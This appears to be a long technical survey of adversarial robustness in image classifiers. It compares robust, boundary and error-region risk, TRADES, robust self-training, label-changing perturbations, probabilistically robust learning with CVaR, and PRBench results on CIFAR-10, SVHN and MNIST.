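Boundary error is smaller than the 7% share of unstable labels because it leaves out the two wrong labels that a perturbation can change. In *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, Chowdhury and Urner (2021) count an input towards robust error if its label is wrong or if it lies in the classifier's "margin area", where some perturbation changes the label. Here 10 inputs have wrong labels and 7 lie in the margin area, but 2 belong to both groups, so the total is 15. Adding natural error to instability gives 17%, because it counts those 2 inputs twice. The sum can therefore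 overstate robust error but never understate it.

Zhang and colleagues give a small example to show that minimizing robust error can favour a constant classifier. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε with alternating correct labels.

| | Follows the stripes | Always outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural error | 0 | 1/2 |
| Boundary error | 1 | 0 |
| Robust error | 1 | 1/2 |

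The classifier that follows the stripes is never wrong on a clean input, but its robust error is 100% because every input is within ε of a stripe with the other label. The constant classifier has the lowest possible robust error. Arguably, a perturbation into the next stripe also changes the correct label, so the first classifier's answer there is right. That answer still counts as an error because robust error holds y fixed at the original input's label.

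Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each part of the error. It chooses the network's weights to minimize the average of

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max L(f(x), f(x′)),

where f(x) now stands for the network's scores for all the classes, L is a loss that grows as its two arguments disagree, and the maximum is over x′ in the ε-ball. The first term rewards the correct label on clean inputs. The second penalizes the largest difference that a perturbation can make to the network's own output, and so pushes the boundary away from the data. The search for x′ uses gradient steps. It has to begin at a slightly displaced point, because at x itself the disagreement is at its minimum and the gradient is zero.

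The weight 1/λ controls the balance. In the striped example, the best solution approaches the constant classifier as 1/λ grows. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 network and changes of at most 0.031 to any pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1), a milder form of the same exchange appears:

| 1/λ | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 64.8% | 73.5% |
| 1 | 13.0% | 42.3% | 55.3% |
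| 5 | 18.3% | 31.1% | 49.4% |

On CIFAR-10, natural error doubled while boundary error halved. On handwritten digits, natural error rose much less, from 0.6% to 0.8% over the same range of weights. The robust errors for CIFAR-10 come from a 20-step attack, so a better attack could find more.

Searching for the worst x′ was essential. Zhang and colleagues also trained a network with an older method that instead measures how much the output changes under random Gaussian noise. That network correctly labelled 94.64% of clean CIFAR-10 images but only 0.15% of attacked ones. A larger TRADES network (1/λ = 6) correctly labelled 84.92% of clean images and 56.61% of attacked ones.

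### Learning stability from unlabelled data

The second term of the TRADES loss does not contain the true label y, so one can compute it for unlabelled images, and Zhang and colleagues point out that extra unlabelled images give a better estimate of it. Boundary error does depend on y, because it includes only inputs that the classifier labels correctly. The second term can be trained without labels because it limits instability at every input, whether or not the classifier labels that input correctly.

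Two groups tested this idea in 2019. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, start from the bound that natural error plus instability is at least the robust error. They note that instability is usually the larger part. One well-known adversarially trained network labelled 87% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but only 46% of attacked ones. They try two ways of supplying a target for an unlabelled image:

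- **Online targets.** The network's current output on the clean image is the target for its output on the attacked image.
- **Fixed targets.** An ordinary classifier, trained on the labelled images, labels each unlabelled image once. Adversarial training then treats these "pseudo-labels" as correct.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) argue in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that learning to be stable "should not inherently require labels". Their method, robust self-training, also uses fixed pseudo-labels but trains the final network with the TRADES loss. For CIFAR-10, they added 500,000 images from a large web collection, using a classifier to select likely members of the ten classes. For SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, they removed the labels from 531,000 extra training images so that they could measure how much the labels helped.

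Subtracting the accuracy under attack from the clean accuracy gives the boundary error in each case:

| Training images | Correct, clean | Correct, attacked | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 labelled (TRADES) | 84.9% | 55.4% | 29.5% |
| with 500,000 unlabelled | 89.7% | 62.5% | 27.2% |
| SVHN, 73,000 labelled | 94.7% | 75.3% | 19.4% |
| with 531,000 unlabelled | 97.1% | 86.0% | 11.1% |
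| with the same 531,000 labelled | 97.5% | 86.4% | 11.1% |

The SVHN rows support the argument well. Using the true labels raised accuracy under attack and clean accuracy by the same 0.4 points, so boundary error was as low without them. The CIFAR-10 rows support it less clearly. About two thirds of the 7.1-point gain under attack came from fewer errors on clean images, and the rest came from lower boundary error.

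Uesato and colleagues obtained a similar result with few labels. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the best supervised method labelled 32.5% of attacked images correctly. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised this to 54.1%, close to the 55.5% reached when those images had labels too. In a simplified model with two classes, each with a bell-shaped distribution, they proved that one labelled example is enough if the number of unlabelled examples grows as the square root of the dimension.

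Unlabelled images make a classifier stable only if the training loss penalises instability. When Carmon and colleagues used the same extra images for ordinary self-training, the network labelled 96.4% of clean images correctly and none of the attacked ones. All these scores date from 2019 and do not represent the best current defences.

Pseudo-labels carry the first classifier's mistakes into the final network. According to Uesato and colleagues, with enough unlabelled data the fixed-target method recovers a smoothed version of the first classifier, with the same predictions on clean inputs and stable predictions nearby. If the first classifier were the one with 90 correct labels out of 100, a completely successful run would give 100% stability and 90% robustness. The other 10 inputs would have wrong labels throughout their balls, including the 2 whose labels a perturbation could previously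 correct.

The method works when errors are much rarer than unstable labels. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier mislabels about 4% of clean test images but almost all attacked ones, so making its labels stable helps far more than it hurts. The first classifier needs few labels to be accurate enough. Carmon and colleagues found that training with 8,000 labels plus the unlabelled images beat training on all 50,000 labelled images alone. The method would help less on a task where the first classifier is often wrong.

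### When f(x) can stand in for y

Diochnos and colleagues show that prediction-change risk and corrupted-instance risk are equal when the classifier labels every clean input correctly (f(x) = y), a condition they call initial correctness. To conclude that an attacked input is really mislabelled, one also needs "truth proximity", meaning that the correct label doesn't change within the ball around the clean input.

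A test can leave out the inputs that the classifier mislabels before perturbation, as Sutton and colleagues did in their image experiments. The results then describe only inputs that the classifier initially labels correctly.

If a test includes every input, replacing the true label y with the clean prediction f(x) changes the average score by at most the clean error rate. This holds for both worst-case tests and random noise, because the two comparisons can disagree only where f(x) is wrong. For a classifier with 99% accuracy, the difference is at most one percentage point, which is negligible if an attack succeeds on half the inputs but not in a study of rare failures. If noise changes 0.01% of labels and 1% of clean predictions are wrong, the failure rate is 0.01% when noisy predictions are compared with f(x) and about 1% when they are compared with y.

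The substitution is also unsafe for choosing between classifiers of different accuracy, because a less accurate one can win by being closer to constant.

When a classifier is in use, the correct labels of its inputs are unknown, so only its stability can be checked. Calzavara and colleagues connect such inputs to labelled ones with a property they call resilience. A classifier is resilient at a test input if it is correct and stable there and also stable at every point in a surrounding neighbourhood, any of which could equally well have been the test input. To show why resilience is needed, they give two nearly identical test sets on which the same decision tree is robust at 70% and 40% of the inputs, but resilient at 40% on both.

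Resilience requires a correct label only at the centre of the neighbourhood. But if the neighbourhood is a solid box and the attacker can make any sufficiently small change, every point in the box must have the centre's label. If a point had a different label, the label would switch somewhere on any path through the box from the centre to that point. The classifier would be unstable there, which resilience rules out. For a new input outside all such boxes, a stability check provides no evidence about whether the label is correct.

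## Perturbations that change the true label

Comparing the output at x + s with f(x) or with y assumes that every point in the ball has the same true label, which is false near the true boundary between two classes. Suppose the threshold classifier's rule (0 for negative numbers, 1 for the rest) is also the correct one. At x = 0.5 with ε = 1, the ball runs from −0.5 to 1.5. The classifier correctly outputs 0 on the quarter of the ball below 0, but both tests count these outputs as failures because f(x) and y are both 1. A classifier that never makes a mistake therefore fails both tests at every input closer than 1 to the boundary.

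A classifier that passes both tests at 0.5 has to mislabel some numbers. Moving its threshold to −0.5 gives the whole ball the label 1, which is wrong for every number from −0.5 up to 0.

### Exact in the ball and constant in the ball

Let c(x) be the correct label of x, so y = c(x). Diochnos and colleagues prefer error-region risk, the probability that a random clean input x has some x′ within distance ε where f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The corresponding condition for random noise s is P(f(x+s) ≠ c(x+s)) = 0. A perfect classifier meets this condition at every input, and its error-region risk is zero for every ε.

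Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, calls this comparison "exact-in-the-ball" robustness. "Constant-in-the-ball" robustness uses the fixed true label instead, and its failure rate is the corrupted-instance risk. At x = 0.5, the perfect classifier is robust only in the exact sense and the classifier with the shifted threshold only in the constant sense, so neither property implies the other.

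As with the striped labels of Zhang and colleagues, the constant-in-the-ball risk can be lower for a useless classifier than for a perfect one. One of Gourdeau's examples uses strings of random bits and allows perturbations of at most one bit flip. Suppose the correct label is 1 when five particular bits are all 1.

| Classifier | Constant-in-the-ball risk | Exact-in-the-ball risk |
|---|---|---|
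| Perfect | 6/32 | 0 |
| Always outputs 0 | 1/32 | 6/32 |

The constant classifier fails the fixed-label test only at the one input in 32 whose correct label is 1. The perfect classifier fails at that input, because one flip changes its output to 0, and also at the five inputs one flip away from it. If the correct label instead depends on whether the number of ones is odd, every flip changes the label. The perfect classifier's constant-in-the-ball risk is then 100%, and a constant classifier's is 50%.

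### How far the definitions differ on random bits

When an attacker can flip one bit, the classifier that checks 5 relevant bits and 15 irrelevant ones has an error-region risk of about 19%, compared with a prediction-change risk of 0.002% and a corrupted-instance risk of 3.1%. The attacker can reach an input that the classifier mislabels by setting the five relevant bits to 1, which makes the correct label 1 while the classifier still outputs 0. This takes about 2.5 flips on average, whereas changing the classifier's output takes about 10.

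Diochnos and colleagues prove this pattern for all rules of this kind. If the classifier checks p bits and the correct rule has q, the average number of flips needed to change the output is p/2 + 2^(−p). The average distance to a real error is at most 1 more than the smaller of p and q. Checking more irrelevant bits therefore raises stability without limit, but the average distance to a real error never exceeds q + 1 flips.

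They also measured the difference for a standard learning algorithm on strings of 100 bits. The algorithm starts by checking every bit, and drops a bit if it is 0 in a training example with the label 1. When the correct rule has 20 bits or more, at most about one example in a million has the label 1. A training set of 7,232 examples then almost never contains one, so the classifier still checks all 100 bits. Its error rate on clean inputs is below one in a million. Changing its output takes about 50 flips, but for a 20-bit rule, about 10 flips are enough to cause a real error. With a second algorithm, which checks at most 8 bits, the three definitions gave nearly the same distances for rules of 20 bits or more.

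Another of their results applies to any classifier whose input is n uniformly random bits, whatever the correct rule. If the classifier mislabels 1% of inputs, 1.17√n bit flips are enough to raise its error-region risk to 50%, and 2.34√n are enough to raise it to 99%. For n = 10,000, that is 117 and 234 flips.

The proof uses the set of errors that is hardest to reach. Among all sets that contain 1% of the strings, the one with the fewest strings nearby is a ball, such as the strings with the fewest ones. The number of ones has mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2, so the 1% cut-off is 2.33 standard deviations, or 1.16√n, below the mean. Half of all strings are therefore within 1.16√n flips of the set, and 99% are within twice that distance.

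A stable label doesn't prevent mistakes when perturbations can change the true label. If a classifier always outputs 0 and the correct label is 1 for 1% of inputs, no perturbation changes its output, but 117 flips are still enough to get from half of all inputs to a mistake. The bound applies to any classifier that makes errors, but it depends on the inputs being uniformly random, and Diochnos and colleagues say that such results don't cover images.

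### Digits that change while the label stays

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) produced images of this kind for real networks. They call a perturbed input an invariance adversarial example if the perturbation changes its correct label but not the label the classifier gives it.

They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. For each of 100 test images, a program rotated, shifted and resized training images of other digits, chose a close match and moved the test image towards it. One version changed each pixel by at most 0.3 or 0.4. Another changed as few pixels as possible, about 26 on average in the successful cases. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An altered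 image counted as a success if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a new digit.

| Allowed change | Success, automated | Success, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount | 55% | |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One of the networks they tested was proven to keep the original, correct label for 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automated images with changes of this size, its output matched the original label 96% of the time but matched the label people gave only 63% of the time. On the hand-made images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it guarantees only that the network keeps the original label, which was no longer correct for many of these images.

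Networks with better scores on the usual test tended to do worse on this one. When people relabelled an image after a change of up to 0.4, an undefended network gave the new label 51% of the time. A defended network, Binary-ABS, did so 8% of the time, although it kept the original label for 60% of images under ordinary attacks of the same size. These percentages come from a few dozen images, but every defended network did worse than the undefended one at both sizes. Training against larger perturbations lowered agreement with people further.

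A change of 0.4 per pixel is very large. At 0.5, an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could pass the fixed-label test for images of two different digits.

Tramèr and colleagues use a small model to explain how a network can learn too much stability and still score well on test data. One feature of the input is ½ or −½, and its sign is the correct label. A second feature is 1 or −1 and nearly always has the same sign as the first in the data, but it has little to do with the label elsewhere. A classifier that uses only the second feature is nearly always right on test data, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its output, even though changing the first feature by slightly more than ½ is enough to change the correct label. They suggest that the number of bright pixels plays a similar part in MNIST, where it helps to identify the digit 8. Rotating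 and shifting the training images made networks agree with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended network.

### Changing the shape of the ball

A smaller radius does not always solve the problem. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples, a perturbation of Euclidean length 19 replaces a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A classifier that keeps its label under every perturbation of this length mislabels the pineapple as a goldfinch. A smaller radius would exclude the pineapple from the test, but it would also exclude the noise, which should not change the label.

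This problem affects tests with random noise much less. The failure rate measured against the original label y and the one measured against the noisy input's correct label c(x+s) differ by at most the probability that the noise changes the correct label. If the true boundary is nearly flat and the input has many dimensions, this probability is tiny even when the noise is several times as long as the distance to the boundary.

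For worst-case tests, several groups have proposed keeping the fixed label and changing the region in which it must hold. Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020), in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, let the attacker use only the points in the ball that are closer to x than to any other data point. In their example, the points (1, 1) and (2, 1) belong to different classes. With ε = 1, each lies in the other's ball, so every classifier fails the usual test for at least one of them. The restricted regions never overlap, so a classifier can pass at every data point, however large ε is. As ε grows without limit, the only classifier that does so is the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of its nearest data point (apart from ties). The test therefore measures agreement with that rule. It also applies only to a given set of data points, not to new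 inputs.

Chowdhury and Urner give each input its own radius. They show that a fixed radius only slightly too large can make the classifier with the lowest robust error disagree with the most accurate one on half of all inputs. A radius small enough to avoid this can be too small for other inputs. Suppose the data consist of (−1, 0.9) and (1, 0.9) in one class and (−1, 1.1) and (1, 2) in the other. The two points on the left are 0.2 apart, which limits a common radius to 0.1. A horizontal boundary at height 1 is then optimal, although the boundary on the right could be much farther from (1, 0.9).

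Their definition requires f to keep its label on the largest ball around x where the Bayes classifier, the most accurate one possible, keeps its own. Since nobody knows the Bayes classifier, they instead use a ball whose radius is half the distance to the nearest data point with a different label. In the example, the radii are 0.1 on the left and 0.55 on the right. They prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on random points from these balls still becomes accurate, but the sample size in the theorem exceeds 3^n, or about 10^1,466 for a small colour image. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) has the related aim of finding the largest regions on which a classifier can still match the Bayes classifier's accuracy.

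Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, make the limit depend on direction. They call a direction u unsafe if moving far enough along it from x changes the correct label. Let g(x, u) be the distance at which the label first changes. The threat of a perturbation s is the largest value, over all unsafe directions u of length 1, of

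max(s·u, 0) / g(x, u).

If a perturbation s changes the correct label, it points in an unsafe direction and goes farther than g in that direction, so its threat is above 1. A perfect classifier therefore gives the same label under every perturbation with a threat of at most 1.

Computing g exactly requires knowing the true boundary. For ImageNet, they used the directions from x to 50 training images of every other class and set g in each direction to half the distance to that image. They compared 150 common corruptions, such as blur and noise at various strengths, with perturbations that turn one photograph into another of a different class. A limit on the threat could exclude the class changes and still allow most corruptions, whereas any limit on the largest change to a pixel that excluded the class changes would also exclude many corruptions.

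The method can easily handle complete replacements of one photograph by another, because it takes its unsafe directions from such pairs. The pineapple is harder, because a perturbation of length 19 can have a threat above 1 only if one of the chosen training images is less than 38 away. In images with 150,528 pixel values, two photographs whose values typically differ by 0.2 are 78 apart, so the method would probably rate the pineapple as safe.

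Muthukumar and colleagues also retested six defended networks, allowing only perturbations that met limits on both pixel change and threat. The best score rose from 25% to 32%. They interpret the higher scores as a sign that the threat limit removes unsafe perturbations. But they set that limit at 16/255, far below 1, so it also removes many perturbations that leave the correct label unchanged.

With only two data points on a line, the practical versions of all three methods place the boundary halfway between the points. Suppose the true threshold is again 0 and the data points are −0.9 and 0.1. Each method then requires the label 1 for numbers just above −0.4 (with ε = 1 for the Voronoi version), but the perfect classifier labels them 0, so it fails at 0.1. More data near the true threshold would reduce the error.

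### Small balls and well-separated classes

The definitions differ much less if the correct label never changes within the ball. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the usual tests meet this condition. In four image datasets, the distance between images of different classes was much larger than the perturbations researchers normally allow. If the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the class of the nearest data point gives the same correct label at every point closer than r to an input, so accuracy and constant-in-the-ball robustness are compatible.

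This is a good reply for small perturbations of photographs. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is about 0.03 per pixel value. Gourdeau considers classes such as boats and dogs well separated, whereas a handwritten 3 easily becomes an 8. The reply becomes weaker as ε grows. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 32/255, or about 0.125, can move a CIFAR-10 image from one class towards another, and some defences aim to resist perturbations of that size.

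A gap between data points also doesn't mean that the true boundary is far from them. The points −0.9 and 0.1 are 1 apart, but a boundary at 0 is only 0.1 from the second point. Tramèr and colleagues explain that training doesn't penalize excessive stability when the data have this kind of gap, because there are no examples from the region where the correct label changes.

Kim and colleagues object that small balls leave larger attacks unexamined. Training for small balls can also reduce accuracy outside them. In the MNIST experiments, even networks trained against changes below 0.1 per pixel were worse than the undefended network at recognising digits with larger changes.

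### Finding the correct label of a perturbed input

The fixed-label test requires only y, which comes with the data, whereas measuring error-region risk requires the correct label at every point of every ball. Gourdeau acknowledges this disadvantage and proves that it also limits learning.

Suppose the correct label is a copy of one of the first three input bits, and those bits are always equal in the data. No number of examples can show which bit is the label. A majority vote of the three bits never changes after a single flip, so its constant-in-the-ball risk is zero. But if the label is the first bit, flipping that bit changes the correct label and leaves the majority unchanged, so the exact-in-the-ball risk is 100%. Gourdeau's proof uses two equal bits and shows that if the true rule is one of the two at random, every classifier has an average exact-in-the-ball risk of at least one half.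 A more general theorem rules out efficient exact-in-the-ball learning from random examples for every data distribution, unless there are at most two candidate rules and they disagree on every input.

A better measure of distance would not avoid the difficulty. Tramèr and colleagues consider a distance that always places inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes. Constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, because with one labelled example per class, it would classify every input correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example.

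People can label a sample of perturbed inputs, as the forty participants did. If the perturbations are random, the labeled sample estimates P(f(x+s) ≠ c(x+s)), with the usual sampling error. A worst-case guarantee would require the correct label at the points nobody sampled.

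## Training for correctness on all but a small share of perturbations

A worst-case guarantee requires the correct label at every point of the ball, including points that random noise would practically never reach. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose tolerating the rare failures instead. They pick a tolerance ρ and train the classifier so that, for as many clean inputs as possible,

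P(f(x+s) ≠ y) ≤ ρ,

where y is the fixed true label and s is a random perturbation from the ball. For example, the threshold classifier at x = −0.9 with y = 0 and ε = 1 is wrong on 5% of the ball, so it meets the condition for ρ = 0.05 but not for ρ = 0.01.

They argue that adversarial training loses accuracy on clean inputs because it overcompensates for a few rare events, and that a classifier allowed to fail on those events could keep its accuracy.

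### The ρ-essential supremum

Networks learn by reducing a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. Ordinary training with noise reduces the average loss over the ball, and adversarial training reduces the highest loss, or supremum. Robey and colleagues instead reduce the ρ-essential supremum, the smallest number u such that the loss exceeds u with probability at most ρ.

Suppose the loss is 0.1 on 90% of the ball, 2 on another 9%, 5 on the last 1%, and 100 at one isolated point. The average is 0.32 and the supremum is 100. The ρ-essential supremum is 0.1 for ρ = 0.1, 2 for ρ = 0.05, and 5 for ρ = 0. Setting ρ = 0 gives the ordinary essential supremum, which ignores only sets of measure zero, such as the isolated point.

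Symmetric noise, such as uniform noise, can still produce asymmetric losses, so Robey and colleagues are mistaken when they write that ρ = 1/2 gives the average loss for symmetric noise. In the example, ρ = 1/2 gives 0.1, while the average loss is 0.32.

### The training algorithm

The ρ-essential supremum is hard to minimize directly, so the algorithm replaces it with the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. For a continuous loss, this is the average of the worst share ρ of the losses. It is never smaller than the ρ-essential supremum, and it equals

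min over α of { α + E[max(loss − α, 0)]/ρ }.

In the example with ρ = 0.05, the best α is 2 and the result is 2 + (0.01 × 3)/0.05 = 2.6. Training alternates between finding α and improving the network:

1. For each image in a small batch, draw M random perturbations and compute the loss for each.
2. Raise α if more than a share ρ of these losses reach it, and lower α if fewer do. Repeat with fresh perturbations, T times in all.
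3. Change the network's weights to reduce the amount by which losses exceed α. Perturbations with losses below α have no effect on this step.
4. Move on to the next batch.

Rare failures still affect the substitute, CVaR. If the loss on the worst 1% of the ball rises from 5 to 500, the ρ-essential supremum at ρ = 0.05 stays at 2, but the CVaR rises from 2.6 to 101.6. The algorithm therefore trains on perturbations that the original objective leaves out, but only if it draws them. Robey and colleagues use M = 20 draws, which include a perturbation from the worst 1% only 18% of the time.

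The researchers chose ρ by trying values from 0.01 to 4 and found that larger values tended to give better results under noise, possibly because training was unstable at small ones. A ρ above 1 has no meaning as a share of perturbations, and in the algorithm it makes every update lower α. Once α is below all the losses, every perturbation counts equally and the method becomes ordinary training with noise. The researchers list the values they tried but not the ones they used for their main results, so ρ is harder to interpret in practice than in the definition.

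### High accuracy under noise, almost none under attack

The experiments used CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST. Each pixel value could change by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and by up to 0.3 on MNIST. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD) with ten steps. The last column gives the share of test images that the network labelled correctly for at least 99% of perturbations, estimated from 100 draws per image.

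| Dataset | Training | Clean | Noise | Attack | Correct for 99% of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| | adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 84.15% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| | probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 93.77% | 0.71% | 88.55% |
| SVHN | ordinary | 94.44% | 94.28% | 2.72% | 89.42% |
| | adversarial (PGD) | 91.19% | 91.29% | 44.89% | 83.82% |
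| | probabilistically robust | 95.00% | 94.81% | 3.11% | 91.74% |
| MNIST | ordinary | 99.37% | 98.82% | 0.01% | 96.66% |
| | adversarial (PGD) | 99.16% | 99.10% | 94.45% | 98.34% |
| | probabilistically robust | 99.32% | 99.25% | 26.03% | 98.54% |

On CIFAR-10, the new method kept nearly all the clean accuracy and had the best noise scores of the ten methods compared. In the last column, it beat the strongest competitor, an adversarial method called DALE, by 5.65 points (rounded to six in the paper). Under attack, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. At least 87.8% of the test images passed the 99% criterion but still had an adversarial example in the same ball.

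The 99% criterion is also noisy. With 100 draws, an image passes if at most one draw causes an error, so an image with a true failure rate of 2% passes about 40% of the time.

### Why the tolerance costs so little accuracy

Robey and colleagues also prove that the conflict between accuracy and robustness disappears in high dimensions for any ρ above zero. Their proof covers a linear classifier and two classes, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in every direction. An input fails if it is on the wrong side of the boundary or within a distance v of it, where a plane at distance v from the center of the perturbation ball cuts off a share ρ of the ball's volume. In n dimensions, v is about ε·Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ)/√n.

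Take two equally common classes whose centres lie 2 from the boundary, with ε = 1 and n = 3,072:

| Requirement | Distance v | Inputs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label for the clean input | 0 | 2.3% |
| Correct for 99% of perturbations | 0.042 | 2.5% |
| Correct for every perturbation | 1 | 15.9% |

Their formula gives the same best linear classifier for all three requirements in this case, so the tolerance changes only the score. The 99% requirement barely changes the score because it requires only 4% of the margin needed to withstand an attack of length ε. This is the same √n gap found for flat boundaries.

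A second theorem shows that, for any tolerance ρ₀ below one half, there is a set of candidate classifiers for which the number of training examples needed grows as log₂(1/ρ₀) in worst-case learning but stays constant in learning with tolerance ρ₀. The candidates output 1 except in small pockets, which together take up no more than the tolerated share of perturbations. Learning with tolerance ρ₀ can therefore ignore the pockets, while worst-case learning must account for them because an attacker could choose a perturbation that lands in one.

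### Later comparisons with adversarial training

Robey's 2025 thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, repeats the claim that the method needs considerably less computation than adversarial training. The PRBench measurements by Zhang and colleagues contradict this. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, one pass through the training data took 61 seconds with the CVaR method and 30 seconds with PGD training. The longer time is expected because, with M = 20 and T = 10, the CVaR method evaluates the network 200 times per image just to set α.

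They also used stronger attacks. The CVaR network labelled 41.79% of images correctly under ten-step PGD and 33.45% under twenty steps, but none under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. Robey and colleagues had found that lowering ρ improves accuracy under ten-step PGD, but this improvement may be an artefact of a weak attack.

PRBench's result that adversarial training usually does better even under noise depends on how the benchmark scores noise. The scores cover only the images that a network labels correctly when clean, which favours networks with low clean accuracy. Multiplying by the clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that are correct when clean and also correct for at least 99% of perturbations of up to 0.03 per pixel value:

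| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | 99% criterion, correct images only | 99% criterion, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 89.82% | 85.2% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0% | 92.56% | 83.2% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 98.01% | 82.2% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 98.24% | 84.8% |

Under the weaker noise, when all images are counted, simple training with noise ranks first and PGD training last. The order changes again under stronger noise, with changes of up to 0.12. PGD training then leaves 79.5% of all images correct on average, compared with 66.4% for noise training and 61.4% for CVaR. PGD training therefore does best under noise well beyond the strength used in training, but under the weaker noise its loss of clean accuracy outweighs the benefit.

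Zhang and colleagues restricted the scores to correctly classified images because Robey's code included misclassified ones, and they object that a network can be "robustly wrong". That objection applies to tests that compare the network's label for a perturbed image with f(x), its label for the original image. But Robey's published formula compares it with the true label y, so a stable wrong label already counts as a failure.

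AT-PR, the last method in the table, combines the two approaches. It runs several PGD attacks on each image and trains on the adversarial example with the largest region of errors around it, because removing a large region lowers the failure rate under noise the most. It kept more clean accuracy than PGD training and nearly matched its accuracy under attack, but took 160 seconds per pass.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* moves the emphasis in the opposite direction from CVaR. It also trains on adversarial examples, but multiplies each one's loss by a weight that shrinks exponentially as the loss grows, so the most extreme examples count least. The paper derives the weights from a lower bound on the probability that noise leaves the label correct. Written out, the bound is

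1 − (average loss under noise)/(lowest loss of any misclassified point).

With the usual cross-entropy loss, the bound's denominator is at least log 2 (0.693), because a network that mislabels a point gives the true class a probability of at most one half. At that value, guaranteeing 99% correctness requires an average loss below 0.007. The paper treats the denominator as constant, so raising the bound means lowering the average loss under Gaussian noise. The idealized objective is therefore ordinary training with noise, but the practical method also draws adversarial examples and rescales their weights within each batch. In the paper's experiments, the method consistently improved performance under noise, and its weights also helped when added to PGD training, but neither result implies better resistance to the worst perturbation.

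### When the clean input itself is wrong

As with the probability-zero condition, the label at x itself can be wrong. *It begins with a boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues, 2023) shows that this permits absurd solutions. A classifier can mislabel a data point by extending a thin spike of the wrong label to it, and the original objective counts no loss there as long as the spike fills at most a share ρ of the ball.

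Their remedy is to take the larger of two losses for each input:

max { loss at x, ρ-essential supremum of the loss over the ball }.

With a loss of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, an input now fails if the classifier mislabels it or mislabels more than a share ρ of its perturbations. The average loss is the ordinary error rate plus the share of inputs that fail only because of their perturbations. This second term is a probabilistic counterpart of the boundary error in TRADES. Bungert and colleagues interpret it as a kind of perimeter because, for small balls, it is proportional to a weighted length (or area) of the decision boundary.

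If a share t of the perturbations cause errors, the ρ-essential supremum is 0 for t ≤ ρ and 1 for t > ρ, while CVaR rises as t/ρ until it reaches 1. With ρ = 0.1 and t = 0.01, the loss is 0 under the ρ-essential supremum and 0.1 under CVaR. Bungert and colleagues prove that a best classifier exists for CVaR, but could not prove this for the ρ-essential supremum.

They also examine whether the method turns into adversarial training as ρ approaches zero. With CVaR and uniform noise, the lowest achievable loss approaches that of adversarial training, for both the original and the corrected objective. But the classifiers that achieve it may differ. Their example has three data points, which we can place at 0, 0.9 and 2.5 on a line, with ε = 1. The first two have the label 0 and the third has the label 1, and their probabilities are 40%, 20% and 40%. Consider a classifier that outputs 1 between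 1.5 and 3.5 and at the single point 0.9, and 0 elsewhere. At ρ = 0, only the input 0.9 fails, so the loss is 20%, which is the lowest possible. An attacker can also move the input 0 to 0.9, where the classifier outputs the wrong label, so its adversarial risk is 60%, compared with a lowest possible adversarial risk of 20%.

This happens because uniform noise around 0 never lands exactly on 0.9. Bungert and colleagues prove that the discrepancy disappears if the noise is half uniform and half drawn from the data points inside the ball. The correction to the objective does not remove the discrepancy, because the maximum adds only one point per ball, the clean input.

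### The Bayes-error limit and its tiny worst-case radius

Even the best possible classifier makes errors when the same input can belong to more than one class. The lowest achievable error rate is called the Bayes error. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, ask how it limits the share of inputs that are correct when clean and keep the same label for all but a share κ of perturbations. Their answer depends on a link back to worst-case stability. According to their Corollary 3.6, each input that an optimal classifier labels stably with tolerance κ is also worst-case stable within a radius of

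ε(1 − (2κ)^(1/n)).

Here the noise is uniform, κ is below one half, and ε limits the change to each pixel value, so the ball is a cube. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the label a fills at least a share 1 − κ of the cube around x, and another label b fills at least as much of the cube around x′.
2. In the overlap of the two cubes, at most a share κ of a cube's volume can lack the label a, and at most κ can lack b. Every point lacks at least one of them, so the overlap is at most 2κ.
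3. The overlap shrinks fastest if every coordinate moves by the same amount t, and its share is then (1 − t/(2ε))^n. So t is at least 2ε(1 − (2κ)^(1/n)).
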